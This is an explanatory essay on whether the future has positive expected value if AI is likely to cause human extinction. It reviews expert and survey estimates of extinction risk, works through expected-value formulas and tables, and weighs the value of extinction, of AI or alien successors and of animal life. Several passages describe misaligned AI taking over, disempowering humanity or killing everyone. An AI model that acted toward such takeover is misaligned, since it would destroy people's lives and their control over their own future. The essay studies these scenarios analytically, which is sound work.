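# Is the expected value of the future positive if AI is likely to cause human extinction?

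## The question and the arithmetic behind it

The expected value of the future is an average over the ways history might go from here. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Insurers use the same method to set premiums, and moral philosophers use it to compare choices with uncertain results. When they apply it to the whole future, one of the possible outcomes is human extinction.

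Advanced AI is the main reason people now take human extinction seriously. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives a sceptical account of the episode. Some people who think AI will probably kill everyone still conclude that the expected value of the future is large and positive, though it may seem more natural to conclude that it is very small or negative. Their argument fits into four lines.

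Premise 1: If humans go extinct, the future is worth about zero.

Premise 2: Humanity has a real chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

Premise 3: The futures in which humanity survives are good on average.

Conclusion: The expected value of the future is positive.

The conclusion follows, or very nearly, though the word "about" in the premise on extinction needs some care, and the arithmetic below shows how much. The premise about survival doesn't require survival to be likely. A chance of one in ten is enough, and so is one in a thousand, provided the surviving worlds are good enough to outweigh any negative value of extinction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that those worlds are good on average, and the average depends on how bad the bad worlds are as well as how common they are. If four surviving worlds in five are worth 130 and the fifth is worth −20, the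 average is 100. If nineteen in twenty are worth 100 and the twentieth is worth −2,000, the average is −5, even though almost every surviving world is a good place to live.

A total is "positive" relative to a zero point, the outcome assigned a value of zero. Writers on this subject usually choose an empty universe, with nobody in it to enjoy anything or suffer, so a future counts as positive if it is better than that and negative if it is worse. The choice of zero point can change whether a future counts as positive, even though it doesn't change how options rank. For example, adding 50 to the value of every outcome keeps the ranking the same but moves a future from −20 to +30.

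Human extinction means the death of all humans with no human descendants, whether or not machines or other beings remain. People who regard AI successors as a kind of heir will not readily assign zero value to an extinction that leaves such successors behind. The broader term existential catastrophe covers any event that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and includes cases in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. A permanent loss of control to AI systems would be the obvious example. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines existential catastrophe equally broadly. It uses Surviving for the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe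 this century, and Flourishing for the expected value of the future if we do avoid it.

### How likely is extinction?

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction run from zero to near certainty. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI, which leaves open the chance that nobody will build one. Growiec and Prettner collected figures for what people in the field call p(doom), usually the probability of human extinction within this century. They put Yudkowsky at almost 100 percent, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, at zero. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had given figures of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews. All of these figures are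 secondhand and date from March 2025 or earlier.

The public debate intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called the figure "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade cautioned that it approached people through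 its contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to Smartmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

That kind of selection affects surveys less. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest recurring one and has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment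 of humanity was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

Only one in ten of those invited responded, so people with strong views may be over-represented, though it is not obvious which way that would push the average. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, who have been publishing less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names from. The answers were more than eighteen months old when the results were published, which is a long time in this field.

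The disagreement within the sample matters more than its midpoint. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the general version of the question, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent fell in a much narrower range, from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' answers should not be counted as further expert opinion, because Kauk thinks they probably echo the training data, including published polls.

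Forecasting contests have produced lower numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. Kauk notes that the estimates of the specialists and the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at prediction) differed by roughly a factor of ten. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 9 percent in February 2025, with about 8 points of that from AI. Growiec and Prettner caution that Metaculus forecasters can safely bet on survival, because nobody would be alive to collect if they lost. The same caveat applies to any contest of this sort.

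One can also reject the whole calculation. Klainerman grants that AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by self-play, and that AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying model. But he denies that such systems come close to the self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence that many extinction scenarios require, and he calls predictions that AI will soon kill us all irresponsible. His argument is about what engineers have demonstrated so far, and it gives a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but not by any particular amount. It also gives a reason to expect less value if we survive, since much of the hope for an enormously valuable future depends on the same machines that Klainerman does not expect.

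### What a "doom" figure counts

These estimates mostly measure different things. The AI Impacts question covers both extinction and severe, permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who expects AI systems to take control but leave humans alive may answer 30 percent while putting extinction at 2 percent. News coverage and scholarship also blur this distinction. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but Christiano's own words concern a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Growiec and Prettner report Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but in Ord's book *The Precipice* it is the probability of existential catastrophe, which is a wider category.

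Estimates also differ in the period they cover and the conditions they assume. Hinton's estimate is about 50 percent in Growiec and Prettner's collection but 10 percent in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, where it is the chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering two different questions. In the same article, a panel of more than 270 experts also gives 10 percent, but for an event that kills over a million people or costs over 100 billion dollars within five years. That would be a terrible disaster, but humanity would survive it. Estimates of p(doom) also differ from estimates of p(doom given advanced AI). Someone who agrees entirely with Yudkowsky and Soares about what a superhuman AI would do, but sees an even chance that governments stop anyone from building one this century, should report about 50 percent for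 the century.

AI Impacts has also asked a question that is closer to what the argument needs, because it covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reproduces the wording from the 2022 round. Respondents assume that machines will at some point reach high-level intelligence (roughly, that they can do every task better and more cheaply than people). They then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

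A separate group of researchers put a similar question to AI specialists in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the median answers: 20 percent for extremely good, 27 for on balance good, 16 for more or less neutral, 10 for on balance bad and 2 for extremely bad. (These add up to 75 rather than 100 because each is a separate median, and the median answers for different outcomes can come from different people.) In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of this group gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In the journal version of the study (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least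 a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

These answers give some support to the premise about surviving worlds, though less than it may appear. They are probabilities, and an expected value also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. On the 2019 medians, extremely good outcomes were ten times as likely as extremely bad ones. Leaving aside the three middle categories, the balance is positive unless the extremely bad outcomes are more than ten times as bad as the extremely good ones are good. The survey does not measure that ratio. Its worst category also combines extinction with futures that might be much worse than extinction. And the respondents' expertise in machine learning gives them no special authority on what a good future for humanity would be.

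### The formula

Let p be the probability of extinction, and let F be the expected value of the future on the condition that humanity survives. If extinction has the value zero, then

EV = (1 − p) × F + p × 0 = (1 − p) × F.

If extinction has a value of zero and F, the value of the future if humanity survives, is 100, then an extinction risk p of 10 percent gives an expected value of 90, a 50 percent risk gives 50 and a 99 percent risk gives 1. As long as p is less than 1, the expected value has the same sign as F. Two people who put the risk at 1 percent and 99 percent must therefore agree on whether the expected value is positive if they agree on F. If F is negative, a higher risk of extinction raises the expected value toward zero.

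Few people really think that extinction is worth exactly zero. Some eight billion people would die, perhaps in pain and terror, and on most views that is bad in itself, quite apart from the loss of what might have followed. Call this cost L. Extinction now has the value −L, and the formula becomes

EV = (1 − p) × F − p × L.

Multiplying out gives F − p × (F + L). If F and L are both positive, this is above zero exactly when

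p < F / (F + L).

The expected value is now positive below a certain level of risk and negative above it. If survival has a value of F = 100 and extinction is a loss of L = 1, that threshold is 100/101, or about 99 percent. At a 90 percent risk of extinction, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1. At 99.5 percent, it is 0.005 × 100 − 0.995 × 1 = −0.495.

Only the ratio of F to L matters for the threshold, so there is no need to settle what one unit of value is.

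| Value of survival divided by cost of extinction (F/L) | Expected value is positive if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The table can also be read from right to left, starting with a probability of extinction and finding how valuable surviving worlds would have to be for the expected value to be positive. At the 10 percent median from the latest AI Impacts survey, they must be worth just over a ninth of the harm extinction would do. At Irving's estimate of 50 percent, they must be worth more than the harm. Most published estimates therefore set a modest requirement, and anyone who thinks the long-run future could hold even a few times as much good as eight billion deaths would do harm will find it met. The requirement rises steeply near certainty. A risk of 99 percent requires surviving worlds worth more than 99 times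 the harm, and a risk of 99.99 percent requires more than 9,999 times. "Almost 100 percent" could mean either, so for people with the most pessimistic views, whether the expected value is positive depends on decimal places that nobody has a method for estimating.

Experts disagree widely about p, which makes it unclear which number to use. Because the formula is linear in p, giving equal chances to a true risk of 1 percent and one of 61 percent produces the same expected value as a known risk of 31 percent. This holds only if F is the same in both cases, and it fails if the things that make AI dangerous also make the surviving worlds worse. If F is the same, a person who treats each survey response as equally likely to be correct should use the mean, 18.3 percent, rather than the more often quoted median of 10 percent. With F = 100 and extinction counted as zero, using the mean lowers the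 expected value from 90 to about 82.

A positive expected value does not mean that the future will probably go well. In the example with a 90 percent risk, extinction is by far the most likely outcome. It is also the median outcome, because if a hundred such futures were ranked from worst to best, the first ninety would all be extinctions. The expected value of 9.1 matches neither extinction, worth −1, nor survival, worth 100 on average. A person can therefore say without contradiction that we will almost certainly all die and that the expected value of the future is positive. It is fair to ask whether an average that so rarely resembles what happens should guide anyone's choices, but the answer does not affect the arithmetic.

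Using a "doom" figure for p does cause problems, because the figure can include futures in which humans survive. Suppose the survey mean of 18 percent consists of 8 points of extinction and 10 points of permanent loss of control with humans still alive. (This split is invented, as the survey does not give one.) Suppose also that extinction is worth zero and the remaining 82 percent of futures are worth 100 on average. If a world controlled by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what humanity would want, is worth about zero, the total is 82 and the simple formula gives the right answer. MacAskill makes that assumption when he groups extinction and misaligned takeover together as roughly zero-value futures. If people in such a world lead tolerable lives worth 20 on this scale, the total is 84. If the world instead contains suffering on a huge scale and is worth −1,000, the same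 18 percent risk gives a total of 82 − 100, or −18.

Even if some futures are terrible, the probability of extinction, p, doesn't change the sign of the expected value, provided p covers extinction alone. Terrible futures in which humanity survives then count toward F, the average value of survival, and can make it negative. Anyone who quotes p(doom) and assumes that every outcome outside it is good and every outcome inside it has zero value has already assumed that the expected value is positive.

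### Three questions that look alike

People who argue about whether the future has positive expected value are often asking different questions. They may be asking whether the future is better in expectation than extinction now, whether one course of action is better than another, or whether lowering the risk of extinction adds value. These questions can have different answers.

Comparing the future with immediate extinction means setting the gamble against one of its own outcomes. If extinction is worth zero, this is the same as asking whether the expected value is positive. If extinction costs L whenever it happens, it is not. Extinction now is then worth −L, and the future beats it by

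(1 − p) × F − p × L + L = (1 − p) × (F + L).

When the future is compared with immediate extinction, the threshold disappears. At any risk short of certainty, the future is better as long as the surviving worlds are, on average, better than extinction. At the 99.5 percent risk in the earlier example, the expected value was −0.495, which is worse than an empty universe but well above the −1 of everybody dying today. Critics who take "positive expected value" as an optimistic claim, and defenders who mean only that universal death would be worse, can argue for a long time without noticing that they agree.

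Choosing between courses of action requires calculating the expected value of each. Suppose that building advanced AI soon carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and that waiting for better safety research cuts the risk to 10 percent but lowers the value of the future, if humanity survives, from 100 to 95. If extinction is valued at zero, building soon has an expected value of 50 and waiting has one of 85.5. Both are positive, but waiting is better, so it would be a mistake to cite the 50 as a reason for building soon. Much depends on which alternatives are compared and whose good is counted. Nick Bostrom, for example, calculated that people alive today could gain from building superintelligence at risks of up to about 97 percent.

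Growiec and Prettner show that developing advanced AI can be the wrong choice even if the resulting future has positive expected value, because the alternative is the ordinary economy and not an empty universe. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses for all humanity. The planner would frequently prefer not to develop the technology if the risk of doom cannot be reduced to zero, even though success would make the economy grow at close to the pace of computing hardware. This does not prove that building it is wrong, because the result assumes realistic risk aversion and can reverse if the benefit people get from growing wealth has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a very large amount to reduce the risk.

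That willingness to pay belongs to the question of whether lowering the risk adds value, and here the formula gives a very direct answer. Cut p by one percentage point and the expected value changes by 0.01 × (F + L). With F = 100 and L = 1, that is a gain of 1.01, and it is the same gain whether the risk falls from 90 percent to 89 or from 11 to 10. The current level of risk drops out, and so does the sign of the total: at 99.5 percent, where the expected value is negative, each point of reduction is worth as much as anywhere else. (Whether it would be better to spend the effort on raising F is a further matter, and MacAskill's model, which multiplies the chance of survival by the quality of what follows, exists to answer it.)

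Lowering the risk of extinction reduces expected value only if F + L is negative, which means that the worlds where humanity survives are on average worse than extinction, even counting the deaths extinction would cause. Someone who believes that should, by this calculation, see no benefit in making extinction less likely. Everyone else has a reason to want the risk lower, whether they put it at 1 percent or 99.5 percent.

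## What human extinction is worth on the scale

The argument for a positive expected value starts by valuing extinction at about zero, and the formula then subtracts a term, L, for the deaths. Extinction is both an event, in which eight billion people die, and a condition, in which there are no more humans. People who agree about how bad the deaths would be can disagree completely about the value of a future without humans. That future need not be an empty universe, since an AI that kills everyone will probably still be running afterwards.

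### Dying out and being extinct

Almost everybody thinks human extinction would be bad. Even most philosophers who would prefer a world without people, such as David Benatar, reject killing to bring that about. How bad extinction would be depends on how it happened. An engineered plague would bring weeks of pain and terror, and the victims could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on. Samuel Scheffler has argued that if people expected humanity to end soon, many would stop caring about much of what now gives their lives value. An AI that killed everyone instantly and without warning would cause none of this distress. Epicureans, who hold that death cannot harm the person who dies, might see nothing bad in it. Most other people would say that it harms the victims by taking away the rest of their lives.

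The good years that people alive today would lose to extinction are easy to count twice. The formula already includes them in F, the value of survival, so subtracting them from the value of extinction would count them again. With an empty universe as the zero point, L should cover only the other harms of dying, such as pain and fear, and perhaps the wrong of killing.

Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars can be misread in the same way. He imagined peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone, and held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. His point concerns the gap between extinction and survival, which is F + L in the formula and is huge because F is huge. The size of that gap does not mean that being extinct has an enormous negative value. On the total view, which values an outcome by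 the summed welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, a world with nobody in it is worth exactly zero.

A rough calculation shows how little L matters on the total view. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lifespans of a hundred years, about 500 trillion more people would live. If each of today's eight billion deaths is as bad as a whole life is good, F is 62,500 times L, and the expected value is positive at any extinction risk below 99.998 percent. If each death is a hundred times worse than that, the limit is 99.84 percent. Estimates that include the settlement of other galaxies are far larger than Sagan's.

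The ratio is different on a person-affecting view, which counts outcomes only by their effect on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. F then excludes most future generations and includes only the good that people alive today can still expect. If, to use invented figures, that is 40 good years each, and the manner of dying is as bad as four good years are good, then F is ten times L, and the expected value is positive only if the risk is below about 91 percent. Most published estimates are lower than that, but the most pessimistic are not.

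These two views differ most sharply over an extinction in which nobody is killed. For example, an AI might use honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, saw no obligation to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction imposes nothing on anyone against their will, nobody has grounds to reject a principle that permits it. Henry Sidgwick, who held the total view, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Narveson and Sidgwick disagree about F, though both could assign the resulting empty world a value of zero.

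Some views do give being extinct a negative value in itself. A person might believe that humanity's long projects, such as science or the search for a just society, ought to be completed, or that the dead have an interest in being remembered. For that person, a universe where humans have gone extinct is worse than one where they never existed, though neither contains any welfare. The size of this loss is hard to estimate, but nothing suggests that it grows with the number of galaxies people might have settled, so it probably adds to L without coming close to F. Benatar, by contrast, holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On his view, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, so the worlds where humanity survives have negative value.

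### What an AI civilization might be worth

Unlike an asteroid that sterilized the Earth, an AI that killed everyone might build a civilization afterward. Total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is, so they have to consider how much welfare that civilization would contain. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, on their view, an unaligned AI civilization is not clearly worse than a human one. The essay calls AIs "unaligned" if they don't share human preferences, and it starts from the premise that utilitarianism gives those preferences no special weight. Utilitarians care whether the beings who fill the universe are conscious and enjoy their lives or, on some versions of the theory, whether they get what they want.

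The essay argues that even the usual example of a misaligned AI, a machine that turns galaxies into paperclips, could be conscious and take satisfaction in its work. A desire for paperclips seems arbitrary, but so does a person's desire for a luxury watch, and utilitarians still count the pleasure the watch brings. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that consciousness is rare. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if both are conscious, consciousness has evolved at least twice. According to global workspace theory, a leading account, a mind is conscious of information that it broadcasts to many of its parts, and machines could do this too. Because developers train AI systems largely on human writing, even a system with the wrong values would probably have absorbed many human ideas about what is worth having.

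The essay also argues that humans are not utilitarians either. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings for its own sake. The essay suggests that people mostly create other conscious creatures to use them, for example as meat. If aligned AI made people enormously rich, they would mainly spend the money on themselves and their families, and any further conscious minds would be a by-product of the economy, as they would be in an economy run by unaligned AI. The essay concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work on alignment may be worth roughly nothing, though it is clearly good for people alive today.

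This shows that one can't assume an AI civilization is worth zero, but it is a much weaker reason to think that one would be worth about as much as a human civilization. The octopus argument depends on octopuses being conscious, which many people believe but nobody has demonstrated. Even if they are, octopuses and humans both evolved as animals that had to avoid injury and find food, and training may not put the same pressures on an AI. Soares thinks that inner experience is an accident of human evolutionary history and that a system can pursue goals very effectively without it. He imagines a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips and, if not, rewinds time and tries again. It would overcome every obstacle without thinking or feeling anything. The example shows that pursuing a goal doesn't logically require experience. But nobody can build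 such a machine, and a real AI would have to reason its way to its goal, so the example doesn't settle whether real AIs will have experiences.

A civilization of conscious machines might also have no goals that we could endorse. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano, who finds it misleading to think of AI systems as humanity's children and thinks it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. People who see AI systems as possible heirs sometimes argue that a preference for human values is speciesism, a bias like favouring one's own nation. Soares replies that concern for alien and artificial minds is itself a value that humans hold, and that there is no standard outside all minds to appeal to instead. A person can consistently hope that machines with rich lives will settle the galaxies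 and still regard galaxies full of paperclips as a waste. Whether a misaligned AI would create many machines with rich lives is a separate, empirical question.

To value AI civilizations as highly as our own, we need a reason to expect the lives in them to go well. Consciousness makes very bad lives possible as well as very good ones, so if we had no idea which kind these machines would have, the expected value of their lives would be close to zero, however many of them there were. The best reason for optimism is probably that creatures able to redesign themselves would not choose to suffer, but this doesn't apply to any minds they create as tools.

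The definition of "human" can obscure this disagreement. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use the word to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On that definition, humanity might count as surviving even if a conscious AI killed every person on Earth. This moves the AI's future from the extinction side of the calculation to the survival side, but doesn't change the total as long as we count that future only once.

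### Soares's scale and his odds

In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven classes and gave rough odds for each. His scale is useful here because it explicitly sets zero at an empty universe. The three best classes are better than zero, the two called "Meh" are at least as good as zero, and the two dystopias are worse. He used "the universe" to mean the part that civilization from Earth could reach before meeting a physical limit or territory defended by others.

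| Class | Meaning | Odds if a misaligned AI takes over | Odds if aliens take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | about 0 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe of splendid human civilizations | about 0 | 1 |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as a universe of people about as happy as a fairly happy person in 2022 | about 0 | 40 |
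| Conscious Meh | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 1 | 20 |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 9 | 25 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | about 0 | 5 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares described these figures as off-the-cuff and unstable, and did not derive them from a model. He gave them because he thought numbers were more informative than words like "unlikely". He expected Strong Utopia almost without exception if superintelligence is aligned, meaning that people have fully solved the problem of directing it toward what they would ideally want. That is nearly true by definition, since a machine that reliably does what we would ideally want should produce something near the best achievable outcome.

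These odds imply a positive expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that the future's full potential is 1 and there is a 90 percent chance that superintelligence arrives misaligned. The aligned 10 percent contributes at least 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The misaligned 90 percent contributes zero or slightly more, because Soares placed nearly all of it in the two Meh classes. The expected value is therefore at least about 0.095 of the full potential. The deaths of everyone alive would reduce this, but only by a minute amount on the total view if the potential includes whole galaxies. For Soares this is still a disaster, because more than nine tenths of the achievable value could be lost.

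The weak point in this calculation is that "about 0" in Soares's table means less than half a percent, while the scale has no limit on how bad a future can be. If a misaligned AI had a 0.5 percent chance of producing a Strong Dystopia, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. Such a world would cancel the 0.095 if it were about 21 times as bad as the best future is good. People who think the worst suffering far outweighs the greatest happiness could accept that ratio. For them, whether the total is positive or negative would depend on a probability that Soares rounded to about 0.

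Soares's later work, including the book with Yudkowsky, is mainly about how likely misalignment is. If the likelihood is 99.9 percent, the same calculation gives at least 0.00095, a hundredth of the earlier figure but still positive. One later remark bears on the value of the outcomes. Some critics had suggested that an AI might care about people a little and keep them alive. Soares answered that any such preference would probably be distorted, and that existing people would probably not be what best satisfied it. Even if they were, he said, the result would probably be unpleasant. A world full of creatures bred to fit an AI's distorted idea of a human could be worse than nothing. If we take that possibility seriously, half a percent looks too low for the two dystopias combined.

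### Animals, extraterrestrials and a universe that is not empty

Other beings might also take humanity's place. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz) mostly argues that the futures in which humanity survives are good, but it also considers what happens if humanity doesn't. Most causes of human extinction would spare some life on Earth. Another species might develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years the planet has left, and eventually settle space. Extraterrestrials might take over more of our region if humans were not there.

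Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person. If humans disappeared and these animals remained, many populations would probably recover, because humans have so far affected them mainly by destroying their habitats and reducing their numbers. Recovery would be good if the animals' lives are worth living and bad if they are mostly short and painful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find the evidence on the quality of these lives unclear but possibly negative.

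Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a civilization of some other species would be worse than ours by our standards, meaning the preferences we would have after long and well-informed reflection. They assume that these preferences depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants would be more likely than another species to share them. Several people who read a draft disagreed and thought their considered values would not depend on being human at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also concede that another species, such as intelligent ants, might be better at coordination and so less likely to lose control of its own AI.

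Soares is fairly hopeful about aliens. He gives 42 chances in 92 to an outcome that is Pretty Good or better and 5 to a Weak Dystopia. Even without counting the two utopias, the average would be negative only if the dystopias were more than eight times as bad as the Pretty Good worlds are good. He still thinks an alien future would lose most of the value that a human one could achieve. He prefers aliens to a misaligned AI because evolution might have given them some concerns that we would recognize, such as care for offspring, while AI training is much less similar to our own evolution.

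How bad extinction is depends on its cause. If a plague killed everyone, later species or aliens could still settle the region around Earth. Soares guesses that the nearest advanced aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, so they might well arrive, but late. A misaligned AI would probably occupy the region and keep others out. If aliens would on average produce something good and the AI would produce nothing of value, extinction by AI is worse than extinction by plague, even if both kill the same people equally painfully.

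The universe may also already contain things of moral importance, such as some form of sentience in fundamental physics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance that our descendants will discover such things at 20 percent, which is a wild guess. If some of them are bad, extinction would end humanity's chance to improve them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents would devote a quarter of their altruistic resources to improving them, and would spend 40 times as much on altruism as on malice. On these guesses, humanity would relieve up to about twice as much harm as it deliberately created. But the estimate leaves out new suffering that people cause unintentionally, as they do in factory farms, and including it could reverse the result.

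### How a replacement changes the sums

Let R be the expected value of whatever follows humanity, measured against an empty universe. Extinction is then worth R − L, and the formula for the expected value of the future becomes

EV = (1 − p) × F + p × (R − L).

The difference in value between survival and extinction is now F + L − R, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the expected value by a hundredth of that difference. The table uses a 90 percent risk of extinction, with F = 100 and L = 1.

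| Value of the replacement (R) | Expected value of the future | Gain from cutting the risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 117.1 | −0.19 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 9.1 | 1.01 |
| −5 | 4.6 | 1.06 |
| −50 | −35.9 | 1.51 |

A better replacement raises the value of the future and lowers the value of preventing extinction. Someone who thinks AI successors would do half as well as humanity should be much more optimistic about the future as a whole, but has only about half as much reason to prevent extinction. Preventing it becomes harmful only if the successors are worth more than F + L, which is 101 here. Believing that AI systems can be conscious doesn't commit someone to a value that high. The row with R = 5 multiplies Soares's one-in-ten chance of a conscious AI future by a generous guess that such a future is worth 50, and it differs little from the row where extinction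 leaves nothing behind.

If what replaces humanity is bad enough, the expected value is negative even if every world where humans survive is good. With a 90 percent risk of extinction, this happens when R is below about −10. With a 10 percent risk, R would have to be below −899. Someone who is confident that AI will kill everyone therefore has more reason to consider what it would do afterwards than someone who thinks the risk is low.

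Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider how optimists and pessimists about humanity would value extinction if another civilization might replace us. They assume that this civilization would have a worse ratio of good to bad than ours and would probably contain less of both. Suppose an optimist expects a human future with 150 units of good and 50 of bad, a net value of 100, while a pessimist expects the reverse, a net value of −100. Suppose also that the other civilization would have a third of the human ratio of good to bad and half the total amount. The optimist then expects it to contain 50 units of each, a net value of 0, and the pessimist expects 10 units of good and 90 of bad, a net value of −80. If there is an even chance that this civilization replaces humanity after extinction, the optimist values extinction at 0 and the pessimist at −40.

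Leaving L aside, the possibility of a replacement leaves the value of preventing extinction at 100 for the optimist but raises it from −100 to −60 for the pessimist. For someone who gives the two views equal weight, it rises from 0 to 20. This supports the paper's claim that the possibility of a replacement should, on balance, make undecided people keener to prevent extinction. But the calculation requires both people to rank the possible futures in the same order, as the paper acknowledges, and the result is sensitive to the numbers. If the other civilization had nine tenths of the human ratio and the same total amount, the optimist would value it at about 92 and the pessimist at about −108, and preventing extinction would be worth only about 4 to the undecided person.

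With AI, the chance of a replacement is much higher than 50%, because the system that causes the extinction would also go on to settle space. If a pessimist about humanity assigns an expected value of −100 to human survival and −150 to a misaligned AI, preventing the AI takeover is worth 50. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that for this reason even a person who gives great priority to preventing suffering would probably want to prevent extinction by AI. This reasoning assumes that the AI would fill space with minds that suffer. Soares thought it nine times as likely that the AI would fill space with unconscious machinery as with conscious minds. In that case the replacement would be worth about zero, and the same pessimist would still prefer extinction to human survival.

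## Reasons to expect the surviving worlds to be good

Most examples so far have assumed that survival is worth 100, but the argument for a positive expected value needs a reason to think that F, the value of survival, is above zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a detailed one. They take the total view and apply it to every being that can feel, whatever its species. They concentrate on futures in which our descendants settle space, since those could contain far more beings than Earth ever will. They begin by extrapolating from the present, which is largely inconclusive, and then ask what the people or machines in charge of the future will want.

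### Extrapolating from today

The crudest forecast of a spacefaring civilization is today's world copied onto many planets, with its people, farms and wildlife. Human lives are probably good on average. In nearly every country, more than half of people say in surveys that they are happy, and when researchers in the US asked people how they felt during the day, the average answer was 65 out of 100. But people who say they are content may mean that their lives are worthwhile rather than pleasant, and an average can hide a minority whose suffering is intense enough to outweigh everyone else's contentment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think the total value of human lives is positive on a large majority of views, and they expect it to improve, although reported happiness has risen very little recently.

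Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the 93 percent of farmed animals on factory farms probably have lives not worth living. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. They expect factory farming to decline as substitutes for meat get cheaper and people come to care more about animals, but this forecast is partly hope, because meat consumption per person has been growing for more than fifty years.

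Wild animals are the hardest to judge. Most of them are insects and other small creatures that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early, often painfully. The more these small animals matter morally, the worse the average wild animal's life looks.

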